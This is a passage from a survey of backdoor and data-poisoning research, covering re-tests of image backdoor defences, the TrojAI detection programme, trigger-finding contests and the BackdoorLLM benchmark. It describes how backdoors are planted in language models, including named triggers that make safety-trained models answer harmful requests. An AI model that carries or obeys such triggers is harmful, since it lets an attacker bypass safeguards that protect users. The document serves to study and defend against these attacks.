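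The networks' starting weights may explain this. The vision transformer reached 91% on CIFAR-100, which suggests that it had been pretrained on a larger dataset. If the ImageNet networks were also pretrained, a network that then saw only a small clean subset would keep its accuracy and never learn the trigger. Metasift's CA on ImageNet was 71% with or without poison, close to the 69% average of the undefended networks on unpoisoned data, which is consistent with pretraining but doesn't prove it.

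The comparison between datasets also uses fewer than five attacks. Even without a defence, AdvDoor and Narcissus had ASRs below 6% on MNIST and ImageNet-1K. The auditors left some of those results out of their figures, so the ImageNet columns cover three attacks, while the CIFAR-100 columns also include AdvDoor.

Averages at different poison rates are also hard to compare, because they don't all cover the same attacks. Narcissus poisons only one class, which makes up 1% of CIFAR-100, so it could not run at 5% or 20%. Between 1% and 5%, the average ASR fell from 36.7% to 22.0% under PDB and from 33.2% to 20.5% under NAD. The auditors found Narcissus much harder to stop than simple patches, so its absence alone would lower the averages, and the fall may not mean that either defence works better against more poison.

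### What a ruined model does to the attack success rate

NAD's CA of 0.1% on ImageNet-1K suggests that the defended models give every image the same label. ImageNet-1K has 1,000 classes with equal numbers of test images, so such a model is right exactly 0.1% of the time. Its ASR is 100% if that label is the attacker's target and 0% otherwise. NAD's ASR of 50.0% could therefore be an average of these two outcomes rather than evidence of a backdoor that works half the time.

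The averages look like proportions of such models. On ImageNet-1K, NAD's average ASR is 50.0% at four of the five poison rates (including zero) and 42.9% (3/7) at the other. Reback, a training-time defence, averages 62.5% (5/8) on unpoisoned data and 57.1% (4/7) at three other rates. Its CA is 0.1%. The 62.5% cannot be the result of a backdoor, because the training data was not poisoned.

It is still odd that so many models ended up predicting the attacker's class, since a class picked at random would match it only once in a thousand times. A numerical failure could cause this if the software then returned the first class by default and the attacker's target was also the first class.

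A model with very low clean accuracy (CA) can make the same defence look perfect or useless, depending on which label the model predicts. This is one reason to set a minimum CA before averaging attack success rate (ASR) over several models.

### Defending when there is no attack

Most people who run a defence don't know whether their data is poisoned, and many of them will have clean data. Any drop in accuracy that the defence causes still affects their models. Most of the audited papers don't discuss running a defence on clean data.

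On unpoisoned CIFAR-100, the four undefended networks averaged 79.9% accuracy. The table shows what was left after each defence.

| Defence | CA on unpoisoned CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 79.9 |
| ABL | 79.9 |
| PDB | 71.6 |
| Spectral signatures | 69.1 |
| NAD | 68.3 |
| Trap and Replace | 55.3 |
| CBD | 44.1 |
| I-BAU | 39.6 |
| Metasift | 12.6 |
| AIBD | 3.6 |

PDB, one of the two defences that did best on CIFAR-100, lowers accuracy by about eight points. If one training set in a hundred is poisoned, a company that always uses PDB loses those eight points on 99 clean models for each poisoned one it might protect. That loss may be acceptable for a system that reads road signs but not for one that sorts holiday photographs.

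Small differences in the table may come from missing results. BadExpert had a clean accuracy of 82.4%, higher than the average without a defence, although screening inputs shouldn't make a classifier more accurate. Some of its runs probably failed on the less accurate networks, which would raise the average of the rest.

A defence that preserves accuracy on clean data may not do so on poisoned data, so researchers need to test both cases. On ImageNet-1K, accuracy with ABL was 69.7% when no images were poisoned and 0.2% when 0.5% of them were.

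### A score for consistency

To measure how much a defence's results depend on the dataset, the auditors propose the Mean Absolute Difference Score (MADS). For defence $d$ it is

$$\text{MADS}_d = \frac{1}{E\,|D|}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|}\left|\text{ASR}_{d,e}^{(i)}-\mu_{d,e}\right|$$

where $E$ is the number of experimental settings, $|D|$ the number of datasets, $\text{ASR}_{d,e}^{(i)}$ the ASR in setting $e$ on dataset $i$, and $\mu_{d,e}$ the average of those ASRs over the datasets. A low score means similar ASRs everywhere.

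Suppose a defence leaves an ASR of 5% on MNIST, 25% on CIFAR-100 and 90% on ImageNet-1K in one setting. The average ASR is 40%, and the three results differ from it by 35, 15 and 50 percentage points, so the score is the average difference, 33.3. The highest possible score with three datasets is 44.4, which happens when one ASR is 0% and the other two are 100%, or the reverse.

The next table compares that example with two other invented cases. Its last row uses the ASRs the auditors measured for BadNets on an undefended ResNet-18.

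| Case | MNIST ASR (%) | CIFAR-100 ASR (%) | ImageNet-1K ASR (%) | MADS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works well on the small dataset only | 5 | 25 | 90 | 33.3 |
| Ruins every model, which never predicts the target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hardly works anywhere | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| No defence at all | 99.9 | 97.4 | 79.7 | 8.4 |

The first defence does at least as well as the third on every dataset, yet its MADS score is far worse than both the third's and that of using no defence. MADS measures whether results vary, and a defence can get consistent results by failing everywhere or by ruining every model it is applied to.

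Both problems appear among the three defences that scored close to zero. On ImageNet-1K, CA was about 1–2% for I-BAU and about 14% for Trap and Replace. PDB produced no results on that dataset, so its score can reflect only the datasets on which it finished. The auditors mention these failures, but someone who saw only the scores would pick the wrong methods for a large dataset. A more useful summary would give the highest ASR on any dataset, exclude models below a stated CA, and count a run that doesn't finish as a failure.

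### Repeated runs

The auditors repeated one experiment ten times for each defence, using BadNets on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18 and a 0.5% poison rate. Clean accuracy changed little between runs for most defences, but attack success rate varied widely for more than half of them.

A large test set does not protect against this, because it only makes the measurement of one model more precise. If the researcher trained and defended another model, the ASR could be quite different, as the ten runs show.

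The main grid probably has no such repeats. If all three datasets used the same feasible combinations of attack and poison rate as CIFAR-100, testing thirteen defences on four networks would take about 3,000 runs. The 2,798 successful runs are therefore enough for only about one run per combination. Large differences, such as a CA of 71% against 0.1%, are reliable enough, but a gap of a few points in ASR between two defences in a single setting may well disappear in a second run.

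### Whose settings to use

The auditors ran every defence with the default settings from its official code. They call this the only fair and realistic option, but accept that it probably made several defences look worse than they are.

There is a good case for testing defences with their default settings, because a real defender can't measure the attack success rate (ASR) and so can't tune a defence to lower it. Defaults also prevent a common bias in which researchers tune their own method carefully but run competing methods with the repository's settings unchanged. The auditors' rule is to use default settings for every method or tune every method with the same effort.

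But defaults have usually been chosen for a particular dataset, most often CIFAR-10 in these papers. A step size that repairs a CIFAR-10 model can reduce an ImageNet model's accuracy to 0.1%. The defender would notice this and try a lower step size, because she can measure accuracy on clean images without knowing anything about the attack.

The collapses on ImageNet-1K therefore show that the defences do not work there as supplied, but not whether they could work after a few hours of adjustment. High ASRs at a normal CA are stronger evidence against a method, because a defender who sees a normal CA has no reason to change the settings. A fairer test would try the same small number of settings for each defence, choose among them by CA alone, and measure ASR only afterwards.

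The sample also covers only images, and its 16 defences are fewer than a tenth of those in the audit. The auditors chose methods with working public code and preferred ones that were easy to integrate, so methods that are harder to integrate but might be better are missing. For detection, they describe ten poisoned models and no clean ones, so a detector that labelled every model as backdoored would get a perfect score.

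### Running cost

Some defence runs produced no accuracy result to compare. PDB, AIBD and a defence that clusters training images by how well they fit together did not finish within ten hours in some settings. Other runs on ImageNet-1K failed after using more than 300 GB of memory. Several defences also took longer on a model without a backdoor than on one with a backdoor, perhaps because they keep searching when there is nothing to find.

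A defence's running time can grow with the number of classes as well as the number of images. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a possible trigger for each class separately, so it needs 10 searches on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet-1K. A running time reported only for CIFAR-10 therefore gives little idea of the time needed on larger datasets. The auditors ask for the time with and without the defence on the same hardware, so that readers can estimate the added time on their own machines.

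The reported experiments used 78% of a year's allocation of computing credits for two accounts on Snellius, the Dutch national supercomputer. Preparation and failed attempts used the rest. Few research groups could repeat the work to check it, so access to the raw results is important. The auditors write that all results are in a repository, but they promise in a footnote to release the code and additional results only after the paper is accepted.

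### A second re-test with other conditions

A year earlier, *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) re-tested methods that remove backdoors from trained models, on a far larger scale. It covered 16 defences against eight attacks, on three datasets and four networks, at poison rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. This gave 288 attack scenarios and, with repeats, 122,236 experiments.

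They gave every defender the model's weights and a small set of clean images, and excluded methods that need more, such as advance knowledge of the attacker's label. The clean set had 2, 10 or 100 images per class, which on CIFAR-10 is 20, 100 or 1,000 images in total. The smallest set is a severe test for methods that rely on fine-tuning. They drew the images at random ten times for each size, so their averages depend much less on any single draw than those of the later audit.

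Most of the newer defences did not substantially improve on two early ones, either in overall performance or in consistency across settings, even though each new paper reports progress. The later audit similarly found that defences often do worse outside the conditions of their own papers.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Dunnett and colleagues also used default settings. If newer defences have more settings and depend on them more, the results of both re-tests would understate how well they work. Dunnett and colleagues also took their attacks from BackdoorBench and used its default training recipes, including the one for EfficientNet-B3. Wu and colleagues had failed to plant some backdoors with that recipe, so some of the scenarios may have contained little for a defence to remove.

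Their way of reporting accuracy is worth copying. Dunnett and colleagues divide the loss of accuracy by the accuracy before the defence:

$$\text{ARR} = \frac{\text{ACC}_{\text{pre}} - \text{ACC}_{\text{post}}}{\text{ACC}_{\text{pre}}}$$

A fall in accuracy from 94% to 89% gives an accuracy reduction ratio (ARR) of 5.3%, while a fall from 58% to 53% gives 8.6%. Both models lost five percentage points, but the second lost a larger share of its original accuracy.

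These two re-tests contain about 125,000 experiments between them but share no dataset. The earlier one used CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet. Both tested NAD and I-BAU against BadNets, Blended and WaNet at poison rates of 1% and 5%, but their CA and ASR figures can't be compared directly because the datasets differ. Even the 5% rate may differ slightly, because Dunnett and colleagues define the poison rate as poisoned images divided by clean ones, which would make 5% equal to 4.8% of the whole training set.

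### The least that two papers need to share

The auditors give eleven recommendations, from releasing code to testing on several datasets. A shorter list is enough to make two results comparable. The entries in the right-hand column are invented.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Dataset, network, starting weights and training recipe | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 from scratch, 200 passes, standard cropping and mirroring |
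| Attack, exact budget and code version | BadNets, white 3×3 patch added after augmentation, 500 of 50,000 images replaced, release 2.1 |
| Scores before the defence | CA 76%, ASR 97% |
| What the defender has | The finished model and 1,000 clean images from outside the training set |
| How the authors chose the settings | Best CA among five step sizes, with five tries for each rival too |
| Scores after the defence, with their spread | CA 72% ± 1, ASR 6% ± 9, ten training runs, none discarded |
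| CA after the defence when there was no attack | 73% |
| Running time on named hardware | 12 minutes, compared with 95 for training on the same graphics card |

The spread in the sixth row shows that an ASR of 6% in this paper and 9% in another may be the same result. The row on settings shows whether the comparison with rival defences was fair. A claim that the defence is secure would also need a test against an attacker who knows the defence. Such a test appears in 58% of the audited papers.

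Two papers that fill in every row are still not comparable if one used CIFAR-100 and the other GTSRB, because they need at least one setting in common. The auditors want a public list of baseline results that every paper would have to include, but admit that the field would first have to agree on the list and someone would have to maintain it. Until then, authors can get a common reference point by reproducing one published BackdoorBench result.

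## Collections of backdoored models and detection contests

People who download a trained model usually can't see its training data, so they need to tell from the model alone whether it has a backdoor. To test a detector, an organiser trains many models, plants backdoors in about half of them, and has the detector estimate the probability that each model has one.

The largest test of this kind was TrojAI, which IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, started in 2020. NIST ran the evaluations, and four contracted research teams wrote most of the detectors. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) count 19,264 models in 27 datasets. NIST trained another 28,235 models that were surplus or not accurate enough to release.

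### How NIST made and sealed the models

The first models classified artificial traffic signs pasted onto street scenes. According to *Cassandra* (2020), the backdoored half of the models in the two earliest sets was about as accurate on ordinary images as the clean half, so this accuracy did not show which models were backdoored.

The trigger was usually a coloured polygon. In later rounds, some triggers worked only on one class of sign, in one position or in one colour. Others recoloured the whole image like an Instagram filter, which defeats any method that looks for a small patch. A model could have up to four triggers. NIST also put triggers on images of classes they were not meant to affect and kept the correct labels, so the model had to learn the exact rule instead of reacting to every polygon.

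NIST divided most datasets into a public training set, a test set and a holdout set. The test set stayed on NIST's machines, and teams uploaded their detectors as software containers, which NIST ran without network access. A team could submit about every 12 hours, so it might gradually tune its detector to the test set. NIST used the holdout set to check for this.

The programme wanted tools that work automatically, so it never gave the teams the test models, which researchers could have searched for odd behaviour by hand.

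### What changed from round to round

The table shows ten of the 27 datasets. The last column gives the highest AUROC (chance is 50%) that Reese and colleagues list for a single detection method in their chapters on weight analysis and trigger inversion.

| Date | What the models do | Training / test / holdout models | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classify images | 1,000 / 100 / 100 | 91 |
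| February 2021 | Classify images | 1,007 / 288 / 288 | 93 |
| March 2021 | Judge the sentiment of texts | 1,656 / 504 / 504 | 95 |
| September 2021 | Answer questions about a text | 120 / 360 / 360 | 92 |
| August 2022 | Find objects in images | 144 / 144 / 144 | 96 |
| February 2023 | Find objects in images | 121 / 185 / 180 | 93 |
| July 2023 | Steer an agent across a grid | 238 / 238 / 238 | 100 |
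| November 2023 | Spot malicious Android apps | 120 / 120 / 120 | 99 |
| February 2024 | Spot botnet traffic | 48 / 48 / 48 | 72 |
| April 2024 | Generate text (large language models) | 12 / 12 / none | 100 |

The grid models were trained with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. They normally avoid squares of lava, but the trigger makes them walk into one.

NIST reduced the training sets over time, in some rounds to one clean model and one backdoored model, to push the teams towards more general methods. The language-model sets were also small because such models are expensive to produce.

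The perfect score on 12 language models is unlikely to be luck. If six of them had backdoors, random guessing would have a 1 in 924 chance of ranking all six above the clean ones. But the backdoors in that round were unusually easy to find. NIST had fine-tuned the models to give a fixed response to a fixed phrase, such as "mercury laboratory thermometer", and the models had memorised the phrase, so they completed it when given only "mercury". NIST later planted triggers that make a model answer correctly and then advertise a made-up product, in wording that varies between answers.

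### Log loss

NIST first ranked detectors by log loss, also called cross-entropy. If $q$ is the detector's probability that a model has a backdoor, and $y$ is 1 if it has one and 0 if it doesn't, the loss for that model is

$$-\big[\,y \ln q + (1-y)\ln(1-q)\,\big]$$

and the score is the average over all models. Lower is better. A detector that always answers 50% gets 0.693, which *Baseline Pruning-Based Approach to Trojan Detection in Neural Networks* (2021) uses as the mark for random guessing. The next table shows an invented detector that is right about 80 models out of 100, at three levels of confidence.

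| Probability given to its own verdict | Loss when right | Loss when wrong | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no opinion) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 80% | 0.223 | 1.609 | 0.500 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 4.605 | 0.929 |

A detector that is right four-fifths of the time but always reports 99% confidence has a worse log loss than one that always answers 50%. In practice, one team's detector had an AUROC of 71% on the image models of August 2020, clearly better than chance, but its log loss was 6.19, about nine times that of always answering 50%.

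Teams soon learned to cap their probabilities to avoid the largest penalties and spent a lot of time on such adjustments. NIST eventually made AUROC the main score because it depends only on how the detector ranks the models.

Switching from log loss to AUROC hides poor calibration. A detector that gives every clean model a 98% probability of having a backdoor and every backdoored model 99% has a perfect AUROC, but a buyer with one model to check would learn nothing from a result of 98%. Log loss would penalize the detector for assigning such high probabilities to clean models.

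### Weight analysis

Weight analysis, one of two approaches the teams converged on, looks for traces of a backdoor in the model's parameters without running the model.

1. The defender collects models of the same kind as the suspect one, some known to be clean and some known to have backdoors.
2. She reduces each model's weights to a list of numbers, such as the smallest, largest and average weight in each layer. The list may also include singular values, which describe how strongly a layer stretches its inputs in different directions.
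3. She trains an ordinary classifier to tell the two groups apart from these lists.
4. She computes the same list for the suspect model and gives it to the classifier.

If a backdoor trigger makes a network classify images of every class as "airplane", the network must map a much wider range of features to that class than to any other. The last-layer weights for "airplane" then tend to have an unusually large sum, which is one trace of the backdoor.

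Weight analysis is fast. One team's version took about ten minutes to check a whole round of small networks that detect malicious PDF files, and it reached an AUROC of 99%. The same pipeline reached only 75% on the object detectors from February 2023. Reese and colleagues report that the approach generally gets worse as models grow, probably because a large network can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes.

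The order of the neurons is another obstacle. Renumbering the neurons in a hidden layer doesn't change what a network computes, so the 500th weight in one model may not correspond to the 500th weight in another that started from different random weights. The defender can sort each layer's weights by size before comparing models, but this discards each weight's original position.

Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network avoid this problem because their neurons stay in the same order, and the defender can subtract the original weights to see what changed. NIST therefore trained models from scratch where it had the resources to.

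### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger by searching for an input pattern that would work as one. For an image classifier $f$, a basic version takes clean images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and a suspected target label $t$, and solves

$$\min_{m,\,p}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f((1-m)\odot x_i + m\odot p),\; t\big) + \lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

where $p$ is the pattern and $m$ a mask that sets where the pattern covers the image ($\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication). The loss $L$ is small when the model answers $t$. The last term penalises large masks, and $\lambda$ sets how much size matters.

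For each label, the defender starts with a random pattern and repeatedly adjusts it with the model's gradients until adding it to any image makes the model predict that label. If a tiny patch is enough for "airplane", while other labels need a patch that covers half the image, the model probably has a backdoor.

This method needs the model's weights, some clean inputs and a lot of computing time. The search itself doesn't need other models, although many teams trained a classifier on a collection of them to interpret the patterns they found.

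The search becomes much larger when a trigger works on inputs from only one class. A model with 20 classes has 20 possible targets, but 380 pairs of source and target. K-Arm, a method from the Purdue team, searches the most promising labels first and cuts scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two well-known methods that search every label. For object detectors, existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model, while NIST allowed ten minutes. The same team's ODSCAN finished in a few hundred seconds by narrowing the search to likely classes and regions.

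Text poses a different problem because a word can't change gradually as a pixel can. Some methods replace the unknown word with a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary, adjust the weights using gradients, and slowly force the mixture towards a single word.

For language models, the Purdue team's BAIT searches for the planted response instead of the trigger. A model trained repeatedly on the same response assigns very high probability to each next word once it has the first. BAIT therefore tries every item in the vocabulary as the first word after ordinary prompts, follows the most likely continuations, and flags the model if the probability stays unusually high. This should work best for fixed responses and less well for ones that vary, like the advertisements.

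Trigger inversion did better on some of the harder rounds. In the February 2023 round, which used object detectors, it reached 93%, while a linear classifier trained on the models' weights got between 51% and 56%.

### Did detectors learn how NIST makes models?

A detector trained on NIST's models may learn a side effect of how NIST made them instead of a general sign of backdoors. In the runs Reese and colleagues examined, test scores were not much better than holdout scores, so the teams don't seem to have exploited repeated submissions. But NIST made both sets the same way as the training set, so a detector that had learned such a side effect would do well on all three.

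The evaluators therefore took detectors from three rounds of image models (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) and tested them on models from the other rounds. The ARM-UCSD team's December detectors did well on the December models but poorly on the other two sets. The Purdue–Rutgers team's February detectors also did well on the August models and reasonably on the December ones. All three sets came from NIST, so even the better result shows only limited transfer.

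Another test used models that NIST had left out of the official sets because their backdoors worked too rarely. For question answering, the median loss of AUROC was under five percentage points. The effect was much larger for language models. Four detectors had perfect scores on the official test set, where every trigger had an ASR above 95%, but on a small set with weaker backdoors, the worst of them fell to about chance.

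Some evidence points to wider transfer. A detector for reinforcement-learning agents reached 99% on one lava environment and 98% on another without adjustment. The detector measures how strongly each part of the agent's view affects its decisions, and agents with a backdoor seem to lack the normal aversion to lava. This may be a general sign of this kind of backdoor, but it may depend on both environments having lava.

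BAIT averaged 98% over 125 language models, only 12 of which came from TrojAI. BAIT's designers made the other 113, including three by fine-tuning OpenAI's closed models. This broader test is better evidence than another NIST round, though the designers also chose what kinds of backdoor to plant.

A separate analysis suggests that many detectors worked well on a new architecture or source dataset but were extremely sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. A real attacker chooses those settings, and the defender usually doesn't know them. Adapting a detector from images to text also took the teams considerable work, even when the basic idea stayed the same.

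### From detection to repair

TrojAI initially aimed only to find backdoors. IARPA extended it in 2022 to include removing them, since throwing away an expensive model is often impractical. NIST scored repairs by a measure called fidelity:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{ACC}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ACC}_{\text{before}}}$$

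ACC is accuracy on clean inputs or, for language models, the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Because fidelity multiplies two factors, a ruined model can't score well, whereas the defence effectiveness rate gives such a model about 50%. If a repair cuts ASR from 90% to 9% and accuracy from 80% to 72%, its fidelity is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. For a clean model, the first factor is set at 1.

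On image classifiers, a simple method that prunes weights scored 0.52, while one from the SRI team scored 0.97 (0.94 elsewhere in the final report). SRI's method corrects the network's internal activity for each input. It learned to do this from 288 models that NIST made for an earlier round, half of them with backdoors, so it may also depend on how NIST made them.

Repairing language models was much harder. On a leaderboard with entries up to late December 2024, the best fidelity was 0.52, and triggers still worked 66% of the time on average. The leaderboard's averages imply that 9 of the 21 test models were clean. A method that left every model unchanged would score 1 on those nine and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.43, only slightly below the best entry.

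Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is an unsolved problem. They call large language models a "security crisis" and describe traditional detection methods as obsolete for them. The perfect scores of April 2024 seem to conflict with this view, unless they reflect how easy the planted phrases were to find.

Their main practical advice is to use defences at every stage, from collecting data to monitoring the deployed model, because a detector can miss a backdoor and a repair can leave part of one behind. Some backdoors provably escape detection under cryptographic assumptions. Organisations should therefore also check where data and models come from and filter inputs while the model is in use. Combining detectors also helped, and ensembles drawn from several teams did better than those from a single team, though the gains were less consistent on the holdout models.

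### The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge

TrojAI's public data also attracted outside researchers, but other contests set different tasks. The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2022, held at the NeurIPS conference, had one track for detecting backdoored image classifiers and another for working out their targets and triggers. In a third track, contestants submitted backdoored models, and the organisers ran detectors to distinguish them from clean ones. Entries scored better when the detectors' AUROC was lower. A successful entry evaded those detectors, but another method might still find its backdoor.

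For the detection track, the organisers released 250 labelled models for each of four tasks, half with backdoors. They trained every model from random starting weights. One TrojAI team later used these models to test a linear classifier of weights, with and without sorting the weights. The team held back 10% of the labelled models for each test because the labels of the official test set weren't available.

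| Task | Network | AUROC unsorted (%) | AUROC sorted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Small convolutional network | 54 | 87 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 71 | 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 100 | 100 |
| GTSRB | Vision transformer | 44 | 90 |

Sorting helped greatly on these models, but it lowered the AUROC from 100% to 80% on TrojAI's ResNet models from September 2022, where the weights were already comparable across models. To choose the better method, a defender therefore needs to know how a model was trained.

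The classifier could have scored highly without detecting the backdoors themselves if the organisers' training procedure left any other consistent difference between the two halves. Testing on models held back from the same collection can't rule this out.

### Triggers that nobody planted

Trigger inversion can also find a pattern that works in a clean model. If a classifier associates grass with cows, for example, adding a patch of grass to an image could make it label the image as a cow. Other patterns exploit weaknesses that have no obvious meaning to people. Reese and colleagues call such flaws natural trojans and describe false alarms as a problem throughout the programme.

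The success rate of a reconstructed trigger doesn't by itself show whether a model has a backdoor. In object detectors, the search can find patches that work more than half the time even when nobody planted a backdoor. When there is a real backdoor, the reconstruction is often imperfect and works only 50% to 70% of the time, so the ranges overlap.

Ex-Ray, another Purdue method, compares the features that a suspected trigger changes with those that normally distinguish the two classes. If a patch turns cats into dogs by changing only the features that separate cats from dogs, Ex-Ray treats it as natural. Adding this check improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17% to 41%. NIST also tried to make its models resistant to natural triggers during training. This widened the difference between planted and natural triggers, but the two could still be confused.

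The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge asked contestants to find triggers planted in language models from the Pythia family, given the models and the harmful texts that the triggers produce. The contest scored the proposed triggers on recall, which measures how closely they resemble the planted ones, and on reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR), which measures how well they produce the harmful texts.

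*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports its own experiments with the contest's models. PEZ, GBDA and UAT are baseline methods that use gradients to search for a prompt. GCG uses gradients to choose which pieces of a prompt to replace.

| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 0.140 | – |
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
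| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GCG (best run) | 0.167 | 0.987 |

GCG almost always found triggers that worked, but they resembled the planted ones barely more than random guesses did. In *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) likewise found high recall much harder to achieve than high REASR. They also describe the difficulty of telling intended triggers from unintended ones.

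If a defender tries to remove a backdoor by training the model to ignore a trigger other than the planted one, the planted trigger may still work. Finding a working trigger is also weak evidence of tampering, because a long enough search might find one in a clean model too.

### The SaTML contest on aligned models

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest at the 2024 SaTML conference in which the trigger had to work on any request. The researchers trained five copies of LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests. They poisoned 25% of the human feedback used in that training so that each copy would comply whenever a request ended with that copy's secret string. They chose this very high poison rate to make the backdoors strong.

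Contestants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each of five models. The organisers added each string to 2,300 unpublished requests and had a separate model rate the safety of the answers, with lower ratings for more harmful ones. The final score was the sum of the average ratings for the five models, and the lowest score won. There were 12 valid entries.

| Entry or baseline | Score |
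|---|---|
| Planted triggers | −37.7 |
| TML (first) | −33.4 |
| Krystof Mitka (second) | −29.7 |
| Cod (third) | −20.4 |
| Random strings (on a separate set of requests) | 4.2 |
| No trigger | 12.0 |

The winning team's triggers closed 91% of the gap between using no trigger and using the planted ones. The vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so even strings of five tokens allow more than $10^{22}$ combinations. The top two entries narrowed the search by comparing the five models, which all started from the same base. The embeddings of the tokens in a model's secret string were unusually far from those of the same tokens in the other models. For four of the models, TML had between 33 and 62 candidate tokens left. Five positions with 62 candidates each give about 900 million combinations, few enough for a random search that changes one token at a time and keeps the changes that help.

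A real defender rarely has four related models with different backdoors, so these results partly reflect how the organisers made the models. Rando and colleagues say research should prioritise methods that don't need such comparisons. The third-placed team relied mainly on mutating and recombining strings to make harmful answers more likely, rather than on comparing models, and scored much worse.

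The results for the fourth model show that a contest's score can reward something other than finding the backdoor. Mitka recovered the planted string, "ILoveAppleJuice", exactly and got a rating of −5.2. TML submitted a string that had no token in common with the planted one and got −7.1, which was the better score under the contest's rules.

All five models had backdoors, so the contest didn't test whether anyone could tell a poisoned model from a clean one. Researchers had already used searches like GCG to find strings that make ordinary aligned models answer harmful requests. Running the same searches on a sixth model, with the same safety training but no poison, would have shown how harmful a string they can find without a backdoor.

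## Resources for language models

Researchers can test a finished language model for a backdoor, but to find out how much poison it takes to plant one, they have to train models on poisoned text. These training experiments are harder to standardise than the image experiments described so far.

Developers usually train a chatbot in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. Instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, then trains it on requests paired with good answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request, with the better one labeled. Reese and colleagues note that poison can enter at any of these stages. Anyone can put text on the web, but the data for the later stages often comes from contractors. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly,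 Rando and colleagues, 2025) suggests that attackers could infiltrate those contractors, though researchers have studied this route less.

In benchmarks of poisoned retrieval stores, where the planted texts never enter the training data, the tester asks a fixed list of questions and counts how often the model gives the planted answer. The attack succeeds only if the search returns the planted text and the model repeats its claim. If the search returns the text for 90% of questions and the model repeats the claim in 80% of those cases, the attack success rate (ASR) is 72%. The result depends on the search software as well as the language model, so a useful benchmark reports both rates. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) lists several papers on such attacks, but its own benchmark covers only preference training.

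Language models also produce open-ended text, so measuring an attack's success can require judging whether a paragraph is harmful or biased. Researchers usually use a program to make that judgment. For an image classifier, they only need to check whether the output is the attacker's label.

The compute needed to pretrain language models is another obstacle. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials for most scores in their image benchmark. Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 language models, which they describe as the largest pretraining experiments on poisoning to date, but ran only three trials per setting. Benchmark suites avoid pretraining by fine-tuning existing models.

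### BackdoorLLM

*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) combines eight attacks and seven defences in one code base and reports more than 200 experiments. The latest version appeared in the NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks track in 2025.

| Family | Attacks | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | BadNets, VPI, Sleeper, MTBA, CTBA | Fine-tunes the model on triggered requests with bad answers |
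| Weight poisoning | BadEdit | Edits some weights directly, using about 15 examples |
| Hidden-state attack | TA² | Adds a vector to the model's internal activity while it runs |
| Chain-of-thought attack | BadChain | Puts corrupted worked examples in the prompt |

Only the five data-poisoning attacks tamper with training data. TA² and BadChain don't change the weights, so their scores are not evidence about the effects of training on poisoned data.

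The data-poisoning attacks differ mainly in their triggers. BadNets inserts the word "BadMagic" at a random place in the request, VPI starts it with "Discussing OpenAI", and Sleeper starts it with "Current year: 2024". MTBA uses one of these three triggers in each request, and CTBA uses all three together.

In the jailbreaking experiments, the attacker wants the model to answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 400 harmful requests that contained a trigger and were paired with harmful answers, plus 400 harmful requests that had no trigger and were paired with safe answers. Half the training data was poisoned, and they trained with LoRA, which updates small added matrices instead of all the weights. The next table shows the share of harmful requests that each model answered. The last two columns are averages over the five attacks.

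| Model | Original model, trigger present (%) | Backdoored, no trigger (%) | Backdoored, trigger present (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 26 | 33 | 84 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 16 | 10 | 90 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32 | 36 | 84 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 83 | 58 | 89 |

An ASR for jailbreaking means little without the score of the unpoisoned model. The last column shows similar ASRs for all four poisoned models, but the original Mistral model already answered 83% of the requests, so poisoning added only six percentage points, compared with 74 on Llama-2-13B.

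Some of these baselines may also be imprecise. The four scores for the original Llama-2 models, with and without a trigger, are all multiples of 1/19 (for example, 26.32% is 5/19). This suggests that each score comes from 19 requests, although the paper describes a test set of 120. With 19 requests, the standard error would be about ten percentage points.

Making the model refuse ordinary requests worked in 82% to 90% of cases on average, depending on the model, while steering the sentiment of its answers worked in 33% to 57%. Sleeper steered sentiment in only 5% to 13% of cases. Li and colleagues suspect that a number like "2024" is not distinctive enough to serve as a trigger. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same trigger produced refusals 93% of the time on Llama-2-13B and jailbreaks 79% to 93% of the time across all four models.

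They also conclude that larger models resist BadEdit better but are more vulnerable to BadChain. The BadEdit comparison does not isolate the effect of size, since both larger models were chat models and GPT-2, one of the two small ones, was not.

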